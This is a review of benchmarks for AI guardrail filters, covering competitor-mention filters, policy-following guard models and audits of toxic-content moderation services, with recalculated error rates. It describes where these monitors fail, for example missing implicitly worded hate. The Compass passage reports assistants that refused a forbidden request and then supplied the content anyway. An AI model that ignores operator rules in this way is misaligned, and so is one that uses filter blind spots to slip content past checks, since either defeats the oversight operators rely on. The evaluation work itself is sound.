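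The vendor, Guardrails AI, chose the texts, set up the competing tools and scored the results. The fairness of the comparison depends mainly on whether Google's and Microsoft's tools received the same list of competitors as the vendor's. According to Guardrails AI's *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here*, the data and code are open, so outsiders can repeat the test. The most credible figures are those that count against the vendor's own product. In the vendor's own test, the product missed 18% of the competitor mentions, and nearly half of what it flagged was wrong.

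### Filters that read a written rule

An operator can also give a filter model the rule in words instead of a list, for example "Do not recommend other car makers or compare our cars with theirs". Such a filter could in principle recognise a competitor from a product name or a description, and the rule could include an exception for partners. The filter would still depend on what the model knows. The model may not recognise a company founded after its training as a car maker, so the operator may want to attach a list anyway.

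Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, trained filter models to apply rules of this kind, such as "Do not give discounts". They gave the rule writers topics including brand consistency and named entities. Their test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, each with a policy that typically contains about ten rules, and the filter must decide whether the assistant broke any of them. The largest DynaGuard model had an F1 of 73.1, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, and 13.1 for LlamaGuard3, a filter model from Meta built around fixed categories of harm.

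A filter's performance on harmful language poorly predicts its performance on business rules. GuardReasoner-8B had the highest average of all the models on six safety test sets, at 81.5, but scored 22.0 on DynaBench. Each DynaBench score covers every kind of rule in the set, so none measures performance on competitor names alone.

Much of DynaGuard's advantage may come from training on examples similar to the test. When Hoover and colleagues trained a smaller model on DynaBench's training examples, its score on the test set rose from 26.7 to 75.4. The same amount of training on safety examples raised it only to 33.3. *LPG* (2026), which presents a competing filter, warns that DynaGuard has probably adapted to DynaBench's phrasing and offers a reworded version of the test. Hoover and colleagues did keep the individual rules in the training and test sets separate, so DynaGuard had not simply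 memorised the answers. But a company's own policy may differ greatly from both sets.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) object in *SafePyramid* that many DynaBench rules, such as "Never use emojis", test general instruction-following more than safety. This objection matters less for competitor names, because "never name a rival" is a similar kind of rule. Their own test pairs each of 1,000 conversations on safety topics with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the filter must identify exactly which rules the conversation broke. GPT-5.5 did so in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when they had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts.

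Those figures understate the accuracy an operator with a single rule could expect. The easiest policies contain 16 rules on average, and one wrong verdict makes the whole case count as wrong. If errors on different rules are independent, 54.0% corresponds to about 96% accuracy on each rule. The policies with exceptions average nearly 29 rules, and 35.3% also implies about 96% per rule, so much of the drop may come from the length of the policy. DynaGuard-8B did far worse, getting every rule right in only 6.5% of the easiest cases even when it judged one rule at a time. Under the same assumption, that is about 84% per rule, on policies where a filter that never flagged anything would be right about two-thirds of the time.

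The errors that Zhang and colleagues found could also affect competitor-name filters. When rules were independent, models often matched keywords without checking who had made a statement or whether the assistant had denied it. A filter with this weakness might treat "I can't recommend Tesla" as a recommendation. When rules had exceptions, a common error was to apply an exception because a phrase resembled its condition. If a bank allows its partner's name only in answers about cash machines, the filter might also allow it in an answer about mortgages that mentions cash.

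Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Compass*, tested a ban on mentioning competitors, mostly without a filter. They wrote policies for eight fictional organisations, put them in the system prompts of seven language models, and sent 5,920 requests. One organisation is a car maker whose assistant must not mention any other manufacturer. On 70 plain requests that each broke one of the car maker's seven bans, each model responded correctly between 29% and 56% of the time. These results combine the competitor ban with the other six.

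A response to a forbidden request counts as correct only if the assistant explicitly refuses. The car maker's system prompt, however, tells the assistant to politely redirect customers who make such requests. An assistant that answered a question about Tesla only with facts about its own company's cars might therefore obey the ban and still fail the test. Strict scoring can't explain all the failures, though. When the researchers examined failures on trickier forbidden requests by hand, they found that in most cases GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had refused and then supplied the forbidden content anyway. An output filter that checked only the opening of such a reply would pass it.

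The researchers then added an input filter. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, read the policy and the user's message and blocked requests it judged forbidden. The results therefore show how well a cheap model applies a written business policy, not how well it checks replies. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the shares of correct responses changed as follows.

| Request | Policy in the system prompt only | With the input filter added |
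|---|---|---|
| Allowed, plain | 99.8% | 94.7% |
| Allowed, but resembles a forbidden one | 96.6% | 37.2% |
| Forbidden, plain | 13.0% | 96.7% |
| Forbidden, but disguised | 3.3% | 54.2% |

The paper's text gives the filter a score above 96% on both kinds of forbidden request, but its table gives 54% to 61% for the disguised ones. The filter worked very well on obvious cases but blocked most of the legitimate but suspicious-looking requests that the assistant would have answered properly. In one such request, someone whose colleague has collapsed asks for the telephone number of the emergency cardiac unit. This looks like a request for a diagnosis, which the healthcare provider's policy forbids. A larger filter model might do better, and the test does not show that written policies always cause this many false alarms.

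### Customers who want a comparison

When a user asks for a fair comparison, several rules apply at once. The assistant should give facts about its own company's products and avoid whatever the operator has banned about competitors. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, tested assistants for 30 fictional companies on requests of this general type. Across the five models they compared, error rates were 2% to 4% when a request involved one rule and 16% to 49% when the same rules applied together. In most failures, the assistant either gave information it should have withheld or left out information it should have given, but not both. Of 1,000 requests to real assistants that they examined, 47.6% involved more than one rule.

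The low error rate for single rules looks hard to reconcile with the results from Choi and colleagues. The difference is probably partly because Liu and colleagues tested newer models, and partly because they accept a partial answer that leaves out the banned content, so a polite redirection can count as correct.

A competitor filter checks only for content the assistant should have left out. In an example from Hoover and colleagues, a user asks an assistant about its capabilities "compared to your competitors", and the assistant describes only itself. DynaGuard marks the response as complying with the rule against praising or criticising other AI companies. It flags only the words "detailed" and "accurate", which another rule forbids in that context, and the assistant removes them. The filter has enforced the operator's policy correctly, but the user still doesn't have the comparison they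 asked for.

The more a rule forbids, the less the assistant can help customers. Under the car maker's ban on any mention of other manufacturers, the assistant could not name a customer's trade-in if another company made it. *Competitor Check*, a chatbot test in the software company Mend's documentation, is less strict. It requires the assistant to always promote its own company's services, but lets it acknowledge that competitors exist and confirm that its own company lacks a feature. A customer could then at least learn that the company doesn't meet a specific need.

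A name filter cannot enforce the milder rule, because permitted and forbidden replies may contain the same name. For example, the rule would allow "Yes, Pizza by Alfredo is a separate business" but not "Order from Pizza by Alfredo instead". The operator would need a filter model that can tell these replies apart, and such models make errors. A name filter would also pass "Other pizzerias in town use frozen dough", which could mislead the customer about a rival without naming it.

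## Labelled test sets for toxic and harmful language

Researchers have tested filters for toxic language far more often than filters for competitors' names, and most of the tests follow the same design. People or models label each text in a collection as safe or unsafe. The researchers then run the filter on every text and compare its results with the labels to count the misses and false alarms. The error rates depend on the texts and on who or what labelled them, as well as on the filter.

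### Fourteen filters on one set of texts

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 openly available filter models on 79,331 English texts in eight categories, including hate speech, harassment, threats and violence. The labels mark 43,393 of the texts as unsafe. Qwen Guard, the mid-sized version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, caught the largest share of the unsafe texts, and MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech classifier, caught the smallest. The table shows seven of the 14 models.

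| Filter | Maker | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | Alibaba | 84.0% | 46% | 0.756 |
| Nemotron Safety | NVIDIA | 77.3% | 31% | 0.761 |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 73.8% | 33% | 0.734 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 45.5% | 12% | 0.586 |
| Llama Guard | Meta | 33.3% | 11% | 0.468 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | OpenAI | 24.9% | 7% | 0.380 |
| MetaHateBERT | University researchers | 15.8% | 10% | 0.254 |

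The paper does not report false-alarm rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures. In its chart for Qwen Guard, safe texts that the filter flagged make up 20.9% of the whole set and safe texts that it passed make up 24.4%, so it flagged 46% of safe texts (20.9 / 45.3). For the other filters, the chart and the results table disagree. Llama Guard's false-alarm rate would be 27% by the chart and 11% by the table. The rates above use the table's recall and precision, which are consistent with its accuracy column.

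Harsh and colleagues rank the filters by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. But a filter that flagged every text would top that ranking with a recall of 100%. Because 54.7% of the texts are unsafe, it would also have an F1 of 0.707, which only six of the 14 filters beat.

Qwen Guard's first place also depends on the researchers' decision to count its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, its recall would have been 46.8%, putting it tenth, and its false-alarm rate would have fallen to about 7%. At that setting it has higher recall and a lower false-alarm rate than ShieldGemma, so it is a good filter by the standards of this test. But an operator can't have the 84% recall and the 7% false-alarm rate together.

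In a comparison of toxic language filters, Guardrails AI reports a "max F1" of 0.718 for its own filter, 0.596 for Google's service and 0.512 for Microsoft's. Max F1 is a filter's best F1 score at any threshold, and finding that threshold requires the labels. The company also reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 for its filter, which means that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 97% of the time. The filter's two figures are compatible if toxic texts are a small part of the set, because even a few false alarms then lower F1. Neither figure is a miss rate, which is the share of toxic texts that a filter fails to flag.

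Larger models did not reliably do better in the test by Harsh and colleagues. The correlation between size and recall was 0.21, which is indistinguishable from chance with 14 models. Some of the differences between models may come from how the researchers ran them. GuardReasoner, for example, was trained to reason before giving a verdict, but the researchers used a simplified prompt that called for a one-word answer. With that prompt, it caught 51.1% of the unsafe texts.

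### Labels from another classifier

About 85% of these texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentences from the web. Their labels are based on scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's scoring service, rather than on human judgement. Harsh and colleagues labelled a text unsafe if it scored above 0.5 on any of seven kinds of toxicity. For most of the set, the test therefore measures how well a filter agrees with an older classifier, and a filter that correctly labels a text Perspective got wrong is marked as wrong.

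All 35,938 safe texts come from this one source, and 28,459 of them (79%) are borderline, with a Perspective score between 0.3 and 0.5. This partly explains Qwen Guard's 46%. By the paper's figures, the filter flagged about half of the borderline texts and about a quarter of those that scored lower. A quarter is still a lot, but neither figure can be used to predict how often the filter would block a routine answer, such as one about opening hours.

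Changing the cutoff for labelling a text unsafe changes every filter's recall, even though the filters' verdicts stay the same. Qwen Guard's recall is 71.2% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 92.3% with a cutoff of 0.7, where only strongly toxic texts count as unsafe. The order of the leading filters hardly changes, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the recall figures. Harsh and colleagues justify a cutoff of 0.5 by claiming that F1 peaks there, but in their table the top three filters have a higher F1 at 0.4.

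Llama Guard missed 18.9% of unsafe texts in the paper's "explicit" categories and 83.0% in its "implicit" ones, and the researchers suggest that it relies on keywords instead of meaning. However, the first figure matches the average for violence and self-harm, and the second matches the average for harassment, profanity and threats. Profanity is highly explicit, and a filter that relied on keywords should have caught it, but Llama Guard missed 87.9% of it.

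Two other explanations fit better. Llama Guard checks for 14 categories of hazard, and profanity is not one of them, so it may have passed swearing because its rules allow it. The test set's categories also come from different sources. Llama Guard caught 63.1% of the unsafe texts from BeaverTails, a human-labelled collection that supplied all the self-harm texts, but 22.0% of those from RealToxicityPrompts, the main source of profanity and threats. The 83.0% is therefore not a miss rate for implicit hate. The filter missed 67.2% of hate speech of all kinds.

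MetaHateBERT was trained to find hate speech, so it can be expected to miss violence and self-harm, but it also caught only 20.2% of the hate speech.

The leading filters look much better on the part with human labels. On BeaverTails, Qwen Guard caught 94.8% of the unsafe texts and WildGuard 93.1%. But Harsh and colleagues kept only unsafe texts from that collection, so it provides no false-alarm rate. A filter with a good average can also still do badly on one set. On 154 forbidden requests from a set called StrongREJECT, Qwen Guard missed 70, while the next five filters in the ranking caught all of them.

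### Texts written to break a rule

Another way to get labels is to start from a rule and write texts that break it. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 policy documents, including the rules of social networks and the codes of conduct of large employers. They used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o to turn the documents into over 1,000 specific rules, then used language models to write texts that break each rule, some openly and some subtly.

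For each unsafe text, a model also wrote a safe version, changing as few words as possible to make the purpose harmless while keeping the sensitive subject. A text that encourages abuse might become one that warns against it. This makes the test hard, because a filter that reacts to the subject will flag both versions. Labels can also be wrong, because each one records what a model was told to write, which may differ from what it wrote.

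Kang and colleagues tested 19 filters. The table shows the recall of six of them on ordinary texts, which were not written to trick the filter. The first column covers rules for messaging and posting on platforms such as Instagram and X. The second covers codes of conduct at firms that mainly supply services and infrastructure, such as Microsoft and NVIDIA, and the third covers codes of conduct at customer-facing firms, such as Apple and Amazon.

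| Filter | Social-media messaging | Conduct at service firms | Conduct at customer-facing firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 12.7% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI moderation, older | 7.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI moderation, newer | 14.7% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | 27.9% | 43.3% | 39.6% |
| WildGuard | 85.1% | 72.3% | 67.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 81.6% | 89.1% | 87.3% |

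On these figures, Microsoft's service misses seven in eight rule-breaking messages and WildGuard misses about one in seven. But WildGuard also flags many safe messages, and its F1 for messaging is 76.0 out of 100. Half the texts are safe, so a filter that flagged everything would score 66.7, and only six of the 19 filters beat that. The services tend instead to flag few texts and miss many that break the rules.

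### Failure or mismatch

A filter can have low recall on this test because it misses content it was designed to catch, or because the test includes content it wasn't designed to catch. Microsoft's classifier, for example, grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If an employee describes a plan to award a contract to a cousin's firm, the plan breaks most codes of conduct but fits none of these categories, so passing the text would be correct under the classifier's own rules.

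The results across subjects suggest that most of the near-zero scores come from a mismatch between the filters' categories and the rules being tested. AWS's filter has a category for misconduct, and it did better on the codes of conduct than on messaging. OpenAI's newer service, which has a category for advice on illegal acts, caught 46.9% of the texts that broke cybersecurity rules but only 0.1% of those that broke rules about writing insecure or biased code. Results also vary by subject within a single platform's rules. For Instagram, the average F1 of all 19 filters was 0.715 on hate speech and 0.273 on identity misrepresentation (accounts that pretend to be someone else).

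Mismatch doesn't explain everything, though. If it did, each service would do well on at least the rules that resemble its own categories. When Kang and colleagues sorted X's rules into 14 categories, Microsoft's best F1 in any category was 0.43, and the best for OpenAI's newer service was 0.66, which is no better than flagging everything. Subtle wording or cautious default settings could account for some of these low scores, but an operator using the same settings would still miss the same content. Audits limited to hate speech, which all these services claim to cover, separate failure from mismatch better.

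*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* describes a test set that the games platform Roblox built from its own rules. It contains 2,872 pairs of a user's message and an assistant's reply. Of the replies, 892 break a rule, but only 169 of those fall under hate speech, profanity, or threats and bullying. Many of the others involve things an ordinary safety filter isn't meant to flag, such as naming a politician or sending users to another website.

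On Roblox's test, Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 3.5%, WildGuard 15.1%, and GPT-4o, which can follow a written policy, 66.3%. Given the numbers of texts in the test, Llama Guard 3's score means it missed at least 92% of the violations, however many false alarms it raised. Yet it scored 84.9% on replies from HarmBench, which covers plainly dangerous requests. Roblox's own filter scored 79.6% on Roblox's test, but only 20.3% when the researchers trained it without the examples they had generated, most of which came from Roblox's policy. Training on the operator's rules evidently mattered far more than general skill at spotting harm.

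Artificial Analysis ran into the same problem in its comparison of filters on users' messages. Some filter models need a written policy, so it wrote one broad policy and used it for all three test sets. Artificial Analysis notes that this policy covered more than the four kinds of harm that Google advertises for its ShieldGemma model. The comparison's headline score also gives each set equal weight, so one of the 450 messages in XSTest, a set designed to provoke false alarms, counts about as much as 11 of the 5,083 real user messages in ToxicChat.

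The distinction between failure and mismatch matters to an operator mainly because the remedies differ. If a service was never meant to cover a rule, lowering its detection threshold will mostly add false alarms, and the operator needs another filter or a written policy. If the provider says the service covers the rule but it still misses violations, lowering the threshold may help.

### Are replies harder to judge?

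Harsh and colleagues tested filters only on users' messages, as did Artificial Analysis, but an output filter checks replies. The best direct comparison uses WildGuardTest, which WildGuard's developers built with separate labels for messages and replies. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

| Filter | Users' messages | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, largest version, strict mode | 88.9 | 78.9 |
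| WildGuard | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| NemoGuard (NVIDIA) | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.0 | 66.4 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B version | 54.2 | 49.9 |

Every filter scores lower on replies, but replies aren't necessarily harder to classify. F1 falls when unsafe texts are rarer, even if the filter makes errors at the same rate. In WildGuard's training data, about 51% of users' messages are harmful but only 22% of replies, according to counts from Roblox's researchers. If the test set has similar shares, a filter with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% on both would have an F1 of 90 on messages and 80 on replies, which is about the size of Qwen3Guard's drop.

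*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared filters on five sets of messages and five sets of replies and averaged the scores, giving larger sets more weight. The better filters score almost the same on both. WildGuard scores 77.7 on messages and 78.0 on replies, and the larger GuardReasoner scores 80.8 and 81.2. Weaker filters score much lower on replies. ShieldGemma's 9B version drops from 68.4 to 55.7, and OpenAI's moderation service from 34.9 to 16.7.

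These averages mix different test sets, so they can't show whether replies are harder to classify than messages either. Scores depend more on the test set than on whether the filter is checking messages or replies. WildGuard scores 94.7 on replies from XSTest but 64.2 on replies from SafeRLHF, where even the largest Qwen3Guard reaches only 70.5. On current evidence, replies are not clearly harder for the best filters, but a weaker filter that does well on messages may still do poorly on replies.

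The Qwen Team found that test sets contradict each other more about users' messages than about replies. It suggests that some designers label a borderline question safe because they trust the assistant to answer it well, while others would block the question. Replies could be easier to label consistently because any harm is already in the text, which leaves less to guess.

Context also seems to help. Kang and colleagues compared how filters did on single statements and requests with how they did on whole conversations, using material on code and cybersecurity. Excluding those with very poor scores, 12 of 14 filters did better on conversations about code and 13 of 14 on conversations about cybersecurity, with an average gain of over five points of F1. The researchers credit the extra context, but they did not run the comparison on toxic language.

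More importantly, the unsafe replies in these collections may not resemble those of a live assistant. Assistants with safety training rarely write unsafe replies, so the Qwen Team used models without it to generate them for Qwen3Guard's training data. Roblox's staff deliberately provoked a model into writing the replies for their test. A customer-service assistant that gives an unsafe reply to an ordinary question may use milder language. Most of the sets also combine insults and hate with weapons, crime and self-harm, so their overall scores don't measure how often a filter misses toxic replies in particular.

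### Other languages and dialects

A filter that works well in English can perform far worse in another language. The Qwen Team tested filters on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 40 languages. WildGuard scored an F1 of 93.9 in English, 80.3 in Spanish, 41.5 in Indonesian and 17.3 in Arabic. NVIDIA's NemoGuard scored 95.4 in English and 21.1 in Arabic.

Training on more languages seems to prevent most of this loss. The largest Qwen3Guard model, trained on data in many languages, scored 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic in strict mode. In loose mode, however, it scored 74.8 in English and 43.5 in Arabic. The filter apparently marked much of the Arabic text "controversial" but classified the English text with more confidence. An operator who chose loose mode after testing it in English would therefore get a much weaker filter for Arabic-speaking users.

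The gap is smaller for replies. On a separate set of translated replies, WildGuard scored 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard's scores barely changed. Other groups built both multilingual test sets, but the Qwen Team chose them and ran the comparison, which included its own filter. Even so, the older filters' scores fell too far for a favourable set-up to explain the drop.

Dialects are easier to overlook, because an operator may not think of them as another language. *Lost in Localization* (2025) presents RabakBench, a set of about 5,300 texts in Singlish (the everyday English of Singapore) and other local languages. On Singlish, AWS's filter scored an F1 of 71.2 for hateful text but only 29.8 for insults and 27.2 for self-harm. A local insult may be an ordinary word, or no word at all, in standard English. But a low score alone doesn't show that the dialect caused it. That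 would require testing the filter on the same insults in standard English, with the same share of harmless texts in the test set.

### How far labellers agree

Every rate so far was calculated as if the labels were correct. The survey by Kumar and colleagues showed that people disagree about toxic language, but a test needs a single label for each example. Roblox had three policy experts label each reply and accepted a label when at least two of them agreed. This rule is sensible, but it gives a reply that split the experts two to one the same weight as one on which they all agreed.

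Published agreement rates can make labels look more reliable than they are. ToxicChat reports that its researchers agreed on 96.1% of 720 texts in a pilot. If about 7% of those texts were toxic, as in the finished test set, two people who each labelled a random 7% as toxic would agree about 87% of the time. Corrected for chance, 96.1% would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.70, which is good but far from perfect. Most of the agreement would be on clearly non-toxic texts.

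When a model labels a test set, its errors affect the filter's measured score. Roblox's researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with those of human experts and found a recall of 90.4% and a false-alarm rate of 9.3%. They used GPT-4o as a benchmark for the models that labelled their training data, and people labelled the test set. If GPT-4o had labelled the test set instead, a filter that matched the experts every time would have seemed to miss about 19% of the replies labelled unsafe, because GPT-4o would have wrongly given that label to many safe replies. If only 10% of the replies were unsafe instead of 31%, the same filter would have seemed to miss 48%.

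Label errors of this size would matter most for the best filters. They can't account for a filter missing 75% of unsafe texts. But in the test by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen Guard missed 16% and NVIDIA's Nemotron missed 23%, and that difference may partly reflect which filter classifies text more like Perspective does.

The Qwen Team trained some models to be strict and others to be lenient, and gave Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label to texts on which they reached different verdicts. The label marks texts near the models' dividing line, and doesn't record whether people disagree about them.

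### Why the miss rates cannot be averaged

These results can't be combined into one meaningful figure for how much toxic language the filters miss, because the same filter can have very different miss rates in different tests. Google's smallest ShieldGemma model appears in three of them. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried it on 1,100 dangerous medical questions and counted 1,044 blocked, so it missed about 5%. (They print a rate of 98.5%, but 1,044 out of 1,100 is 94.9%.) It missed 55% in the test by Harsh and colleagues and 97% on the messaging rules of Kang and colleagues.

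The average of those three figures is 52%, but an operator's actual miss rate depends on the mix of unsafe texts the filter receives. If nine in ten were like the medical questions and one in ten like the messaging texts, ShieldGemma would miss about 14% of them. If the proportions were reversed, it would miss 88%.

Even scores for the same filter on the same test set can differ between papers. NVIDIA's NemoGuard has an F1 of 75.6 on ToxicChat in the Qwen Team's report and 59.5 in Roblox's paper. Differences in the version of the data, the wording of the instructions or the threshold can cause such gaps. *GuardBench*, a 2024 collection of 40 test sets, was meant to give researchers a common standard because its creators found results hard to compare across publications. Mozilla.ai's filter library is stricter. According to its documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the software treats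 two scores as comparable only if they come from the same revision of the data and match on a list of other conditions.

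## Outside audits of commercial moderation services

Operators who rent a moderation service from a company such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon or Google cannot inspect the model behind it. Outside auditors cannot either, and see only the scores that the service returns for each text. An auditor can send many labelled texts and count the errors, or send two sentences that differ by one word and compare their scores. If "Being Muslim is fun" scores higher than "Being Christian is fun", the name of the religion must account for the difference.

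### Five services in 2024

*Watching the Watchers*, by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, presents initial results from an audit of the moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full audit, which Hartmann discusses in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025), added Jigsaw's Perspective and used more than five million queries. The auditors collected their data between March and August 2024, so the results apply to the services as they were then. They ran the main tests twice, about three months apart, and got consistent results.

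They used four datasets. ToxiGen consists largely of statements a language model wrote about minority groups, and the hateful ones are mostly implicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains real posts with stereotypes and other implied insults. Civil Comments contains longer comments by real people, with open abuse, and HateXplain contains short, crude social-media posts. The table gives the results for the first three.

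| Service | ToxiGen, missed | ToxiGen, false alarms | SBIC, missed | SBIC, false alarms | Civil Comments, missed | Civil Comments, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 25.1% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 22.4% | 50.3% | 1.8% | 58.4% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| OpenAI (ToxiGen figures corrected) | 56.0% | 3.3% | 53.4% | 9.0% | 25.6% | 17.1% |
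| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 55.0% | 21.8% | 20.9% | 3.3% |

The full audit reports a 33.2% miss rate and a 5.6% false-alarm rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen. When half the texts are hateful, accuracy is 100% minus the average of those two rates, which would be 80.6%, but the audit reports 70.3%. If that accuracy and the false-alarm rate are right, the miss rate must be about 54%.

The full audit probably swapped its miss and false-alarm rates and misplaced both decimal points, judging by the earlier paper by Hartmann and colleagues. That paper reports a miss rate of 56.0% and a false-alarm rate of 33.2%, which don't fit the accuracy either. But if the false-alarm rate was really 3.32%, the two rates reproduce both the reported accuracy and the reported F1 of 68.1% (an average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts).

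With that correction, four of the five services missed more than half of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. Google's service missed fewer but also flagged 39% of the harmless ones. On Civil Comments, every service missed a much smaller share.

The two datasets differ in length as well as in how implicit their wording is. The comments average 48 words and the ToxiGen statements 18, and longer texts give a classifier more information. Some services may also have been trained on the comments. Jigsaw published Civil Comments, and Hartmann and colleagues suspect from Amazon's near-perfect result that its training data included them.

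HateXplain posts are about as short as the ToxiGen statements, yet the services missed only 4% to 21% of the hateful ones, so length alone does not explain the misses on ToxiGen. The services also flagged 41% to 77% of the harmless HateXplain posts. They seem to have reacted to crude language in general, which catches open hate but misses politely worded hate.

The threshold explains much of the poor performance of OpenAI's service on ToxiGen. The service's area under the ROC curve was 87.2% on ToxiGen and 86.9% on Civil Comments, so it ranked hateful texts above harmless ones about equally well on both. But it gave implicit hate lower scores, and more of these fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more implicit hate. It would have helped Microsoft's service less, because that service's area under the curve fell from 81.7% on Civil Comments to 67.0% on ToxiGen (50%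 is chance).

Some of the texts counted as misses were probably not hateful. Two of the auditors read 1,086 texts that ToxiGen or HateXplain labels hateful but a service had not flagged. Depending on the service, they judged 7% to 12% of these texts not hateful and were unsure about another 12% to 18%. Correcting for this would lower the miss rates somewhat, but not nearly enough to close the gap between implicit and open hate.

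### Harmless texts that the services flagged

The auditors also read 928 harmless texts that a service had flagged and sorted them by the likely reason. The table shows five of the reasons as shares of each service's false alarms.

| Type of harmless text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a minority group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
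| Description of a hateful subject without endorsement | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Slur or swearing in a text that is not hateful | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Counter-speech, which criticises someone else's hate | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur, used by members of the group it once insulted | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |

These are shares of the errors, not error rates. Perspective's 0% for reclaimed slurs does not mean it handled them well, since some could have been counted in the row above, for slurs in general. The sorting also depended partly on judgement. When both auditors sorted the same texts independently, their kappa for wrongly flagged texts was 0.61, which is decent agreement but still leaves considerable disagreement. They thought 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful after all.

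The services' errors harm the people whom a hate filter is supposed to protect. A comment that explains a religious holiday, objects to a racist remark or describes the writer's own life as a gay man can contain the same words as an attack. The services blocked such harmless comments most often when they concerned Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish or Muslim people. They also often missed implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people, so making them more sensitive to the group's name would not have protected this group. Hate against disabled, Asian and Latin American people also tended to go undetected.

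The most extreme result was for Google's service, which labelled 385 of ToxiGen's 400 statements about Jewish people toxic. Only half of the 400 are hateful, so the service must have mislabelled at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

This figure may reflect the audit's set-up more than how well the service detects hate. Google's service scores texts for subjects such as religion, health, finance and weapons as well as for insults and toxicity, and the auditors list all of these among its categories. For each text, they used the highest score among the categories they had chosen as relevant. If those included subjects, any statement about Jewish people could get a high score for religion, and any statement about disabled people a high score for health. The auditors name these two groups as having Google's worst false-alarm rates, which reached 99%.

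The words that raised Google's scores also support this explanation. They included "tax", "weapon" and "Hindu", which make sense as signs of a subject but much less as signs of hate. But Hartmann and colleagues found evidence against it: Google's high false-alarm rate persisted when they changed the choice of categories. They also write that they "cannot entirely rule out an error" of their own. The 385 should therefore not be taken as typical of moderation services, or even as settled for Google's.

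### Changing only the name of the group

Error rates for different groups are hard to compare because texts about one group may be more difficult to classify than texts about another. The word-swap test avoids this problem by comparing each text with a near-copy of itself. The auditors prepared 34 pairs of neutral terms, such as "gay" and "straight" or "Muslim" and "Christian". For each sentence, they subtracted the score with the minority term from the score with the majority term. A negative result means the service rated the sentence as more hateful when it contained the minority term.

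They applied the swaps to 25,738 short template sentences and 9,190 real posts from HateXplain. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Jewish is fun" 0.40, compared with 0.36 for "Being Christian is fun". Sentences naming a minority didn't always score higher. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, compared with 0.33 for "Being white is fun".

Across all the sentences, LGBTQIA+ terms raised the scores most consistently at every service. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Because the two terms refer to overlapping groups of people, the gap probably reflects the contexts in which each term appears in the services' training data. In the HateXplain dataset, for example, 85% of the posts containing the auditors' neutral minority terms are labelled hateful. A classifier trained on posts like these can do well by treating the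 term itself as evidence of hate.

A difference of 0.05 changes the verdict only for a text already close to the threshold, but a difference of 0.24 can push an ordinary sentence over it, particularly if the operator has lowered the threshold to catch implicit hate. Amazon's service showed the largest differences overall, against Muslim and Jewish people, and OpenAI's showed the smallest.

Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" had no large effect on the scores from Google's service, which puzzled the auditors given its many false alarms. The result would make sense if the service was scoring religion as a subject. Both versions of the sentence are about religion, so they would get similar scores, and the swap test detects only differences between the two.

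The two versions must also mean the same thing apart from the group named, which is easier to ensure with templates than with real posts. One HateXplain post claims that Jews run the government, an old antisemitic conspiracy theory. A good filter should score the same claim about Christians differently, because it doesn't repeat that conspiracy theory. Swaps in harmless sentences are more informative than swaps in hateful ones, because a sentence with several insults scores close to 1 whatever group it names, which can hide a bias.

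In a further test, which took more than a million queries, the auditors estimated how much each word contributed to a misclassification by masking parts of the sentence and recording how the score changed. Group names again contributed heavily to false alarms. The hateful sentences that the services missed tended to lack a familiar group name or to contain words that usually appear in friendly contexts.

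### Different verdicts on identical text

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million constructed sentences. The systems were Perspective, two moderation services (one from OpenAI and one from the French company Mistral) and four general-purpose language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

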